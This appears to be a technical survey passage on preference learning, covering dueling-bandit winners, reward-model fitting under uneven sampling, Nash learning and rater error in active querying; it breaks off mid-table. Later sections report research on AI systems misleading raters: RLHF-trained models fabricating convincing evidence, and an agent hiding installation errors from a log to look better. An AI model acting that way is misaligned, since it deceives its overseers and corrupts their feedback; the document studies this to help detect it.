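A developer can learn the von Neumann winner by running two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm against each other. Each copy picks an option, a rater compares the two, and the copy whose option wins gets a reward. Dudík and colleagues proved that, with K options, regret after T comparisons grows no faster than √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. A lottery that draws each option in proportion to how often it has been shown therefore loses to no option by much more than √(K/T). The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of options, and the learner doesn't have to work out which of two nearly tied options is better.

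### Why the target comes first

*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) proves that a learner trying to keep regret low can't always collect comparisons first and choose a definition of the best option later. The proof uses two nearly identical problems with three options. In both, A and B are exactly tied, and each beats C about 90% of the time. A does slightly better against C in one problem, and B does in the other.

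A learner that measures regret by Borda scores has to find out which problem it faces, and it can do so only by showing C. A learner that measures regret against the Condorcet winner has no reason to find out, because showing A or B adds no regret in either problem. Over T comparisons, the hardest difference to deal with is about 1/T^(1/3), and detecting it takes about T^(2/3) comparisons with C. Each of those comparisons adds a lot to Condorcet regret, because C is so much worse than the other options.

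Suk and Agarwal conclude that any learner with the best possible growth rate for Borda regret must have Condorcet regret of order T^(2/3) on some problems, where T is the number of comparisons. A learner designed for the Condorcet winner can reduce this to order √T. Ignoring constants, a million comparisons would give the first learner a Condorcet regret of 10,000 and the second 1,000.

The two targets can conflict even for a learner that already knows all the probabilities. In another of Suk and Agarwal's examples, A beats each of B and C 60% of the time, and B always beats C, so A is the Condorcet winner and B is the Borda winner. The learner has to show some options in every comparison, and no choice is best by both standards, so its regret over T comparisons is at least T/45 by one of them.

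Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, give the current bounds for a related problem in which the learner can show more than two options at once:

| Preferences | Condorcet regret grows like | Borda regret grows at least like |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed over time | ln T × (the sum of 1/gap) | ln T × (the sum of 1/score gap²) |
| Free to change over time | √(KT) | K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) |

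The Condorcet bound for changing preferences still assumes that the same option wins throughout. Akash and colleagues' algorithms match the Condorcet bounds up to constants and come within about a factor of K of the Borda bounds. Borda regret is higher because measuring an option's average win rate requires comparing it with poor options too, while the near-ties in a search for the Condorcet winner add little regret.

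A developer who cares only about the final choice, and not about regret, still has to decide early which kind of winner to look for. In the example where A wins narrowly and B wins heavily, the search for a Condorcet winner uses nearly all its comparisons on A against B, and 15,000 answers about that pair don't show how either does against C or D.

### How often cycles occur

The most detailed evidence comes from search engines. Zoghi and colleagues took 136 ranking methods from a Microsoft dataset, each of which sorts web pages by a single feature. They simulated 400,000 comparisons for every pair, using artificial users whose clicks depended on experts' judgements of each page. They then drew 10,000 random groups of methods for each group size. The probability that a group had a Condorcet winner fell quickly as groups got larger.

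Whether there was a Condorcet winner among all 136 methods depended on how the artificial users behaved. There was none when the users read widely to learn about a topic, but there was one under each of two other models of clicking. Dudík and colleagues consider the first model more realistic, but none of the clicks came from real people.

Zoghi and colleagues also checked how often the different definitions led to the same option in these groups. For the von Neumann winner, they counted any option the lottery could select.

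| Definitions | Groups in which the winners overlapped |
|---|---|
| Copeland and von Neumann | 99.94% |
| Von Neumann and Borda | 77.66% |
| Copeland and Borda | 51.49% |

In this data, choosing between a Copeland winner and the von Neumann winner makes little difference, but choosing Borda instead of Copeland changes the answer about half the time. Some of the agreement between Copeland and von Neumann is automatic, because both pick the Condorcet winner when there is one. Among more than a million groups, Dudík and colleagues found that most von Neumann lotteries contained one or three options and none contained more than five.

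Real human preferences can be much more orderly. Komiyama and colleagues used data on 5,000 Japanese people's preferences among 16 types of sushi, and none of the 560 possible triples in their preference matrix is circular. Mildly fatty tuna is the Condorcet winner and also has the highest average win rate, so it is the best option under all the definitions. Identifying it still takes a lot of feedback. It beats fatty tuna only 51.2% of the time, and confirming that takes about 6,900 units. Confirming the difference between their average win rates takes about 31,000. Gharat and colleagues likewise found a Condorcet winner in votes on language models from Chatbot Arena.

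In theory, cycles look almost unavoidable. Liu and colleagues assume that at least three raters each rank n answers without ties. In the simpler version, every ranking is equally likely. In the other, each rater builds a ranking by drawing answers one at a time. Better answers are more likely to be drawn first, but no answer is more than a fixed number of times as likely to be drawn as another. In both versions, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

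A Condorcet winner is much less likely when there are many answers. With three raters and three answers, and all rankings equally likely, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings give a cycle, or about 6%. With more answers, a cycle doesn't rule out a Condorcet winner, since one answer may beat everything in the cycle. But Liu and colleagues proved that as the number of answers n grows, the probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks roughly like 1/√n with three raters and almost like 1/n with many. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 10% and 1% for 100 answers.

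Liu and colleagues' theorems are a good reason to expect cycles in the majority votes of a few raters on many similar answers, but not in the preferences of a large public. In the version where better answers tend to come first, the chance that a random rater prefers one answer to another follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the preferences of the whole population contain no cycles. Cycles appear because a small, fixed panel of raters is a noisy sample of that population, and with enough answers the noise will produce a cycle. For a fixed set of answers with different scores, a larger panel would make cycles less likely.

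The simulated raters in the Google DeepMind experiments followed the Bradley–Terry model, so the savings there don't show how the methods would handle cycles. An AI judge that scores each answer separately, as Qwen3-235B did in the ActiveUltraFeedback experiment, can't produce a cycle either, because its scores always form a ranking. An AI judge that compares answers in pairs can produce one, because it may, like a person, emphasize different qualities in different pairs.

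A developer can test for both kinds of cycle. To check individual judges for consistency, the developer can show each one all three pairs from a set of three answers. A judge who chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so a rate close to that suggests guessing. Testing for a cycle in the majority's preferences takes much longer. If judges split 60–40 on each pair, finding the majority's preference in all three takes about 450 comparisons, or 38 hours of rater time, for one set of answers.

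## How the choice of comparisons changes what is learned

A reward model gives every option a single score, so it produces a ranking even when raters' preferences form a cycle. Much of the case for active querying rests on the assumption that well-chosen comparisons lead to the same ranking sooner. This holds if the Bradley–Terry model is true. Otherwise, two developers who ask the same raters about the same options but choose different pairs to compare can end up with different rankings, however many comparisons they collect.

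The problem affects fitted scores but not win rates kept separately for each pair, because extra comparisons of a pair only make the estimate of that pair's win probability more precise.

### When the choice affects only speed

Write σ(x) for the Bradley–Terry chance that an option beats one whose score is lower by x. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' answers most probable. At those scores, every option i satisfies

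sum over opponents j of n_ij × [p_ij − σ(s_i − s_j)] = 0

Here n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j, and p_ij is the share that i won. The model predicts each option's total wins correctly, given the opponents it faced.

If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the true scores make every bracket zero in the long run, so they solve the equations whatever the values of n_ij. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. A's score is then one point above B's, and B's is one point above C's, so the model gives A an 88% chance of beating C, even if no rater has compared them. If A does beat C 88% of the time, adding 10,000 comparisons of A and C makes the estimated scores more precise but doesn't change the values they converge to.

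The pairs have to be connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links every option to every other. If raters compared only A with B and C with D, the developer could add 10 to the scores of both A and B without changing any prediction about those pairs, and so could not tell from the data how A compares with C.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, also show that data can fit the Bradley–Terry model for reasons unrelated to raters. If one source supplies every preferred answer and another supplies every rejected one, independently for each prompt, the model fits exactly. An answer's score is then

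ln(chance that the first source writes it / chance that the second source writes it)

A developer can label the larger model's answer as better without using a judge. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a reward model that sees only this feature gives 0.98 to answers with bullet points and −1.25 to the rest. These scores fit the data perfectly, but they measure which model probably wrote the answer.

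### A cycle with uneven sampling

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If raters see the three pairs equally often, A's equation is

0.7 + 0.3 = σ(s_A − s_B) + σ(s_A − s_C)

Equal scores solve this equation and the other two, which have the same form. The reward model therefore gives every option the same score and predicts a 50–50 split on every pair.

Now suppose raters see A against B twice as often as the other pairs:

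- A: 2 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 2σ(s_A − s_B) + σ(s_A − s_C)
- B: 2 × 0.3 + 0.7 = 2σ(s_B − s_A) + σ(s_B − s_C)
- C: 0.7 + 0.3 = σ(s_C − s_A) + σ(s_C − s_B)

C's equation puts C's score exactly halfway between A's and B's. If A leads C by x, then A leads B by 2x, and A's equation becomes 1.7 = 2σ(2x) + σ(x). The solution is x ≈ 0.16, so A comes first, C is about 0.16 behind A, and B is about 0.16 behind C.

| | Raters | Model, even sampling | Model, A–B shown twice as often |
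|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| B beats C | 70% | 50% | 46% |
| C beats A | 70% | 50% | 46% |

The model now gets two of the three preferences backwards. A million more comparisons in the same proportions would give the same scores. But A's lead over C stays below 0.42, however large the share of comparisons between A and B.

Statisticians who rank sports teams face the same problem, because a league's schedule can be uneven. Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, give the example of three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively. If rock and scissors meet more often than the other pairs do, the Bradley–Terry model ranks rock first.

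Pukdee and colleagues explain that training in such cases minimizes the average mismatch between the true and predicted probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. In the example, doubling the comparisons of A and B reduces the mismatch on that pair from 0.082 to 0.031 but raises it to 0.118 on the other two pairs.

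Active rules would respond to this ranking differently. A rule that picks the pair with the closest predicted result would choose A against C or B against C, and the answers would bring the scores closer together again. A rule that picks the pair with the largest predicted difference would keep choosing A against B and reinforce A's lead. Under this second rule, which of the three options finished first would depend on luck in the early answers.

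### Why the scores depend on the sampling

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that when the Bradley–Terry model fails, the learned scores depend on which answers are compared. They consider comparisons where both answers are drawn independently from the same language model. If the best-fitting scores give the wrong probability for even one pair, some other mix of the same answers leads to different scores, even with unlimited data.

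The proof uses the fact that, under the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate against the mix equals its true one. Suppose the fit predicts the wrong chance of y beating z, and that z then becomes more common while every other answer becomes rarer. The true average for y moves towards its true chance of beating z, while the average predicted from the old scores moves towards the wrong chance. The two averages no longer match, so the old scores can't be the best fit for the new mix.

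In the cycle, suppose the language model first writes A, B and C equally often. Every option's average win rate is 50%, counting two copies of the same answer as an even split, so equal scores fit best. Then suppose the language model starts to write B two thirds of the time and A and C one sixth each. A's true average win rate rises to 60%, but equal scores still predict 50%. Refitting the reward model puts A's score 0.41 above B's, and B's 0.41 above C's. The refitted model gives A a 69% chance of beating C, although raters prefer C 70% of the time. It also ranks B above C, the reverse of their order in the earlier example.

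Training causes this kind of change, because it makes some answers more common. Munos and colleagues point out that a developer who collects comparisons in several rounds therefore has to relearn the reward model each time. Their theorem doesn't give the size of the changes, which may be small if the Bradley–Terry model is nearly right.

### What evenly sampled scores measure

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when comparisons are sampled evenly, a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, the average chance of beating the others. A developer who then looks for the highest-scoring output is looking for the Borda winner, perhaps without meaning to. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe the Borda count as one of several voting rules hidden inside training objectives.

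When every n_ij is equal, the equations imply that each option's predicted average win rate matches its true one. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating each opponent, so its predicted average, and therefore its true average, is also higher.

The argument needs even sampling because it compares averages over the same opponents. If a developer draws both options independently from one uneven distribution, every option still faces the same mix of opponents, and the ranking follows the average win rate against that mix. But most active rules choose the two options jointly, so one option may face mainly strong opponents and another mainly weak ones. The scores then need not follow the average win rate against any single mix of opponents.

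Showing every pair equally often is not neutral either, because the fitted scores, like the Borda winner, are sensitive to copies. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that even near-duplicate answers can substantially change the scores that standard training produces. If one exact copy of B is added to the cycle and every pair is shown equally often, the reward model scores A about 0.20 above both copies of B, and C about 0.20 below them. This happens because A gets a second opponent it usually beats, and C gets a second one it usually loses to.

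Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others. If each copy of B counts half, the three scores are equal again. In their test, which used answers to a single prompt and language models as raters, adding near-duplicates changed the weighted scores much less than the standard ones. The method requires a measure of similarity, and its guarantee assumes that people value similar answers similarly. Two medical answers may score as near-duplicates on such a measure even if one recommends 50 mg of a drug and the other 500 mg.

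### How far average welfare can fall

A win rate measures how many people prefer an option but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and prefer other content to information about a grant for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly and harms the poorer ones a great deal.

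*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how large the loss in average welfare can be. It assumes that each user assigns every option a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers A to B with probability σ(β × (u_A − u_B)). A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves with unlimited data. If users pick the worst possible option over the best possible one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

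Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 1% of users value A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value A at 0 and everything else at 0.0043. Raters then split evenly on every pair, so one comparison per user can't reveal that A is special. But A's average utility is 0.01, which is 2.34 times that of any other option. Gölz and colleagues proved that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

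(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

When β is about 4.6, this value is 2.34. The table compares it with the results for reward-based training and for Nash learning. "Limited drift" means the trained model has to stay close to its starting point.

| Setting | Reward-based training | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on drift, options drawn independently | Above 2.34, at most 5.5 | 2.34 |
| Limited drift, options drawn independently | Can grow exponentially with β | 2.34 |
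| Limited drift, options chosen jointly | No upper limit | 2.34 |

An invented example based on one of their proofs shows how the choice of pairs causes the damage. C is an excellent answer from a stronger model, and the model in training can produce only A or B:

| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

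With β = 4.6, raters prefer A to B 68% of the time. Both usually lose to C, but B beats C 5.9% of the time and A only 4.8%, because the minority strongly prefers B. If most comparisons are against C, the reward model fits those results more closely and the comparisons between A and B less closely. B's score overtakes A's once raters compare each with C more than about 34 times as often as they compare A with B. Training then favours B, whose average utility is about a quarter of A's.

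A ratio of 34 to 1 is extreme, and later work suggests that this matters. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers in the comparisons and those the starting model writes. In a representative case of reward-based training with a cap on extreme rewards, they find that distortion grows in proportion to β × B, up to logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the mismatch. A hundredfold mismatch gives a B of about 4.6, and a ten-thousandfold mismatch only doubles it. With no mismatch, reward-based training comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

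This is reassuring for a developer who collects comparisons of the starting model's own answers, but less so for one who uses an active rule, because the unlimited loss in the table comes from choosing the two options jointly. Gölz and colleagues are concerned about Chatbot Arena because it shows new and highly ranked models more often, but the site already gives more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs, which should reduce the effect.

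### Why Nash learning escapes

Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model, which predicts how often raters will prefer one answer to another. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the prediction for A against B matches the true win probability, whether that pair makes up half the comparisons or one in a thousand. In the example with C, the preference model learns that A beats B 68% of the time, and training favours A.

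The welfare guarantee follows in a few steps. The Nash policy at least breaks even with every policy that training allows, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues then use the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve, which is steepest where utilities are equal and flattens as they move apart. If L is the slope at zero and ℓ is the average slope up to a difference of 1, breaking even implies

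L × (Nash policy's average utility) ≥ ℓ × (best average utility)

L is 0.25 and, for β = 4.6, ℓ is about 0.107, so the ratio L/ℓ gives the same bound of about 2.34. The frequency of each pair doesn't appear in the argument.

Munos and colleagues train the policy against a blend of its current version and the starting model. They proved that, for a fixed list of answers, this method converges on the Nash solution if the objective includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. On a summarization task, a large language model acting as judge preferred the best Nash version's summaries to those from ordinary reward-based training 60% of the time. They don't consider the comparison fair, because the two methods relied on different learned models of preferences.

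Nash learning still needs some data on every pair that matters. In Gölz and colleagues' bound for limited data, halving the share of the rarest option can quadruple the number of comparisons needed. A preference model trained on few examples of a pair extrapolates from similar pairs, so its errors still depend on which comparisons the developer chose to show.

### Reweighting by the probability of selection

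A developer who wants to keep using scores can correct them by dividing each answer's weight by the probability of selecting its pair. In the cycle with A–B shown twice as often, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the weights are 2, 4 and 4. Each pair then has the same total weight in the long run, and the three scores are equal again.

This weighting requires every pair to have a known probability above zero of being chosen. Rules that always take the highest-ranked pair, such as DeltaUCB and Zhao and Jun's greedy rule, give every other pair a probability of zero, and weighting can't replace the missing answers. Thompson sampling chooses pairs using random draws, so a developer can estimate each pair's probability by repeating the draws, but some probabilities may be tiny.

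Reweighting also adds noise. Suppose a rule draws 90% of its comparisons from 10 of 100 pairs. Each answer about the other 90 pairs then needs about 81 times the weight of an answer about those 10. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 10,000 reweighted comparisons give only about as much precision as 1,200 random ones. If the Bradley–Terry model was correct, the developer loses that precision without any benefit from reweighting.

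The noise is much lower when the rule for choosing comparisons favours the pairs that matter most for the final result. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, draw one answer from the current policy and the other uniformly from the rest, then divide the result of the comparison by the probability of choosing that pair. They want a policy that no fixed alternative beats by much, so pairs of answers that the policy rarely gives matter less. For m answers, the number of comparisons their guarantee requires grows with m − 1, compared with m(m − 1)/2 when every pair is equally likely. For 100 answers, these expressions equal 99 and 4,950.

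The experiments used only small sets of options. With β = 4, the distortion for the worst-off group of users was 1.093 with active sampling and 1.105 with even sampling on ratings of four coffees. On ratings of six answers by a language model playing different personas, it was 1.059 with active sampling and 1.103 with even sampling. The method also gives different groups different mixes of options, which had a larger effect than the choice of sampling. Ordinary Nash learning, which gives everyone the same mix, had a worst-group distortion of 1.267 on the coffee data.

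### A reserved random sample

A simpler precaution is to choose some pairs at random, keep the raters' answers to them out of training, and check the reward model's predictions against those answers. In the cycle with uneven sampling, about 167 of 500 random comparisons would be A against C. Raters would choose C in about 70% of those, with a margin of error of 7 points, while the reward model predicts 46%.

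At five minutes each, 500 comparisons (a tenth of a budget of 5,000) take 42 hours. With 1,000 options, they would cover about one pair in a thousand. They are enough to measure the average error to within a few points, but not to find the pairs that cause it.

If the developer includes the answers to randomly chosen comparisons in training, those answers limit the noise from reweighting. When a fifth of all comparisons are chosen at random, no answer needs more than five times its normal weight, and the effective sample size is at least a fifth of the total.

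The developer needs a new random sample of the model's answers after each round, because a sample from the starting model won't reveal errors in the rewards for answers that only the trained model gives. The LessWrong post *the perils of optimizing learned reward functions* explains that a low training loss guarantees accurate rewards only where the comparisons provide good coverage, and that training can push the policy into areas they barely cover.

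### Learning the preference matrix

The most direct remedy is to estimate each pair's win probability instead of fitting scores. With 20 options, this means estimating 190 probabilities rather than 19 score differences. Estimating each probability to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 comparisons, or about 18,000 comparisons and 1,500 hours of rater time in total. For free-form answers, a developer has to train a preference model instead.

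A developer who needs a ranking can still convert the matrix into scores afterwards. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) takes the logarithm of each pair's odds and finds the scores that fit these values best, with equal weight on every pair. For K options, this gives

s_i = (1/K) × the sum over opponents j of ln(p_ij / (1 − p_ij))

In the cycle, each option has one term of +0.85 and one of −0.85, so every score is zero regardless of how often each pair appeared. The scores remain well defined when the Bradley–Terry model is false, though they can't represent a cycle. They are also sensitive to pairs in which one option almost always wins. A win rate of 99% contributes 4.6 to the sum and one of 99.9% contributes 6.9, and distinguishing the two rates takes many comparisons.

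Spearing and colleagues' method falls between scores and a full matrix. It sorts the pairs into a small number of groups and adds one correction to the Bradley–Terry formula for each group. It predicted held-out baseball results better than the Bradley–Terry model in all nine seasons they studied. However, baseball teams meet often, so each pair had many results, whereas raters may never see the same two answers twice.

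## Whether active querying picks cases where raters are easy to fool

A table of win probabilities for every pair shows which outputs raters prefer, however unevenly the developer sampled the pairs, but not whether the raters are right. Most raters may prefer a wrong answer because it cites an impressive statistic that nobody checks. This is a systematic error, meaning that most raters make it in the same direction on the same case. A pair is misleading if more than half of raters would pick the worse output.

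Active querying could increase or reduce the number of these errors in the training data. The theory behind it mostly doesn't cover this question. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes that the theory usually assumes that labels contain no errors and that every case is equally hard to label, and that language tasks often violate these assumptions.

### How each rule meets rater error

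A reward model trained on raters' choices learns how good outputs look, which is partly true quality and partly surface appeal. As a rough model, suppose that the two are independent and normally distributed with equal standard deviations, and that raters always pick the output that looks better. They would then pick the worse output in 25% of random pairs. If the standard deviation of appeal were twice that of quality, they would pick the worse output in 35%.

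With equal variation, the error rate depends heavily on how different the two outputs look, measured here in standard deviations of true quality:

| Difference in apparent quality | Chance that raters pick the worse output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 4 | 2% |

A rule that selects near-ties for raters to judge collects the least reliable answers. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between how much a decision reveals and how easy it is to make.

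Mistakes about near-ties can do harm because the outputs only look equally good. In the rough model, their average gap in true quality is 71% of the gap in a random pair, and the better output's lower appeal exactly offsets its advantage in quality.

Rules that search for the winner, such as Double Thompson Sampling, favour outputs with high estimated scores. The best-looking of 100 outputs is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in both quality and appeal. These rules therefore tend to pick outputs that look better than they are and compare them with others that look nearly as good.

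Contrast rules such as DeltaUCB should produce the fewest wrong labels in this model, because a large apparent difference usually reflects a real one. But they can go wrong when they pair an answer containing a fabricated quotation with a blunt but correct one. Raters may choose the fabricated answer by a wide margin, and the label will then look like one of the most reliable in the dataset.

### A pool of 1,000 pairs

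In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 pairs, raters mislabel 10% of the 900 ordinary pairs and 70% of the 100 misleading ones. With random selection, 16% of the labels are wrong. If a rule is five times as likely to pick any given misleading pair as any given ordinary one, 36% of its picks are misleading and about 31% of the labels are wrong.

The obvious remedy is to ask several raters and go with the majority. With three independent raters, this reduces the error rate on ordinary pairs from 10% to 2.8%, but raises it on misleading pairs from 70% to 78%. The table shows the share of wrong labels across all the pairs each method picks:

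| Raters per pair | Random selection | Rule that favours misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 31% |
| 3 | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 9% | 30% |
| Very many | 10% | 36% |

Tripling the cost removes about a third of the wrong labels with random selection, but only about a twentieth with the active rule, where a very large panel does worse than a single rater. Misleading pairs need a different kind of judge, such as an expert or someone with time to check the facts.

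### When the rule stops asking

The opposite danger arises once the reward model has learned the raters' mistake. Suppose it can recognize misleading pairs by a feature such as made-up statistics. After enough answers, it predicts that raters will pick the worse output in 70% of those pairs and the better output in 90% of ordinary ones. A rule that selects pairs with predictions close to 50% will still favour the misleading ones, because 70% is closer to 50% than 90% is.

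If the made-up statistics fool 95% of raters, the prediction for misleading pairs settles at 95%, and the same rule is more likely to select ordinary pairs. It therefore often selects pairs with tricks that fool some raters, but rarely those with tricks that fool nearly all of them. A rule based on disagreement between reward models stops selecting misleading pairs in both cases, once the models predict the same percentage.

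The over-sampling may happen early. If the reward model initially gives the better output an 80% chance of being chosen and raters keep choosing the worse one, that prediction will pass through 50% as it falls to 5%. The rule selects these comparisons most often near 50%, while the raters' answers are turning a correct prediction into a wrong one, and then selects others.

A low share of wrong labels can therefore be a bad sign. If the rule picks misleading pairs a fifth as often as ordinary ones, 11% of the labels in the invented pool are wrong, a smaller share than with random selection. But the reward model still scores the worse output higher in misleading pairs, and training will push the language model towards such outputs. A reserved random sample judged by the same raters won't reveal the problem, so the developer needs cases with known answers.

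### Evidence that people can be fooled

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people misjudged a model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions. The researchers used 250 questions per task.

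They trained the reading model with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Human error, before | Human error, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
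|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely improved. In the first row, people did worse than chance. The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 27% of the full set of tests.

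The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take roughly 15 minutes to read, so people limited to three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the original paper's training. The reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The language model received only a short part of it, which lacked the information needed to answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to give answers that sounded right.

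Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, with the newer Llama 3.1 and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, the model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't rerun the human test or repair the other two set-ups.

This greatly weakens the evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It has less effect on the evidence that people can be misled, because people did approve those wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

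Later studies give less direct evidence. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. In a marketplace test, RLHF also made four kinds of misleading language more common, including vague wording and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). Satisfaction and misleading language can evidently rise together, but these results don't measure how often raters choose a wrong answer over a right one.

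In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistencies in two datasets of human feedback leaned in a particular direction instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that a majority vote can depend on a group of unreliable raters, but not which verdicts were mistaken, because there is no answer key for harmfulness. Neither study repeats Wen and colleagues' human test with a stronger model.

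### When raters can't see what happened

Raters can also be wrong because they see only part of what an AI system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that installs software while a rater reads the log. The agent can redirect error messages so they never appear in the log.

In this version with invented values, a rater who sees nothing in the log thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried:

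| What happened | True value | What the rater sees | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation worked | 6 | Success message | 6 |
| Installation failed, error shown | −4 | Error message | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −6 | Nothing | −0.6 |
| Agent didn't try | 0 | Nothing | −0.6 |

If installation works half the time, an agent that shows its errors has an average value of 1, and the rater estimates this correctly. An agent that hides its errors has an average value of 0, but the rater estimates it at 2.7. Training on the rater's comparisons therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. The rater could prevent this only by treating an empty log as a hidden failure more than two thirds of the time.

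Lang and colleagues proved a general result for cases where the same events always produce the same record. Suppose the feedback favours a policy that isn't really the best. Compared with the best policy, the favoured one must do at least one of two things:

- Deceptive inflation: it leads the rater to overestimate it more.
- Overjustification: it gives up real value to avoid being underestimated, for example by filling the log with details the rater doesn't want.

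The favoured policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger than the best policy's. This difference equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the favoured policy must have a larger average overestimate or a smaller average underestimate than the best policy.

Choosing comparisons better can't solve this problem while the rater sees the same log. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal how much the rater would mind the difference. More answers only reduce the uncertainty in the reward model's scores, and a rule that selects comparisons by uncertainty will then select other cases.

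Accounting for the rater's beliefs might help. In four small tests, standard training never produced the best policy, while a version that was given the rater's beliefs produced it in three. But those beliefs are hard to determine, and showing the rater the hidden errors would be a more direct solution.

### More wrong labels or more harmful ones

Active querying could do harm by collecting more wrong labels, or by collecting them where each one does more damage. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, tested these two explanations separately, using public datasets on breast tumours, banknotes and telescope signals. The active rule asked for labels on the cases closest to the classifier's dividing line. It started with 20 correct labels and added five at a time until it had 120. Uy ran everything 100 times and reversed some of the labels in three ways:

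1. Every label had the same chance of being wrong.
2. Harder cases had a higher chance of being wrong, with the same average across the dataset.
3. Errors were random again, but common enough for the active rule to collect about as many as it did in the second condition.

Comparing the second condition with the third shows whether errors on hard cases do extra harm when their number is the same.

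With correct labels, active selection beat random selection on all three datasets, by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points of accuracy averaged over the learning process. At six of the eight error rates on the tumour data, errors on hard cases reduced this advantage by 0.8 to 1.3 points more than evenly spread errors did. The other two datasets showed no reliable difference between the two kinds of error.

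Uy found no reliable evidence that errors on hard cases did more harm than the same number of random errors. On the telescope data, they did less harm at two of the error rates. The average advantage of active selection over random selection never fell below zero, even with 30% of labels expected to be wrong. At that rate, active selection finished 0.24 points behind on the tumour data, well within the margin of error.

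The choice of measure mattered even without label errors. On the telescope data, active selection improved accuracy by 1.1 points but lowered the detection rate for real signals by 9 points when the false-alarm rate was limited to 10%.

These results are reassuring about hard cases but are weak evidence about misleading ones. Uy kept every label's chance of being wrong below 45%, so the correct label was always the more likely one. The datasets were also tables of measurements, not material written to persuade, and the errors were artificial rather than made by people who had been fooled.

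One-directional errors may be more dangerous. Rehbein and Ruppenhofer (2011), in *Evaluating the Impact of Coder Errors on Active Learning*, trained a classifier to tell which of three meanings the German verb "drohen" (threaten) had in a sentence. They added errors either at random or by relabelling some examples of a rarer meaning as the most common one. The table shows accuracy after 500 new labels:

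| Wrong labels in the pool | Random selection | Active, random errors | Active, one-directional errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.3% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
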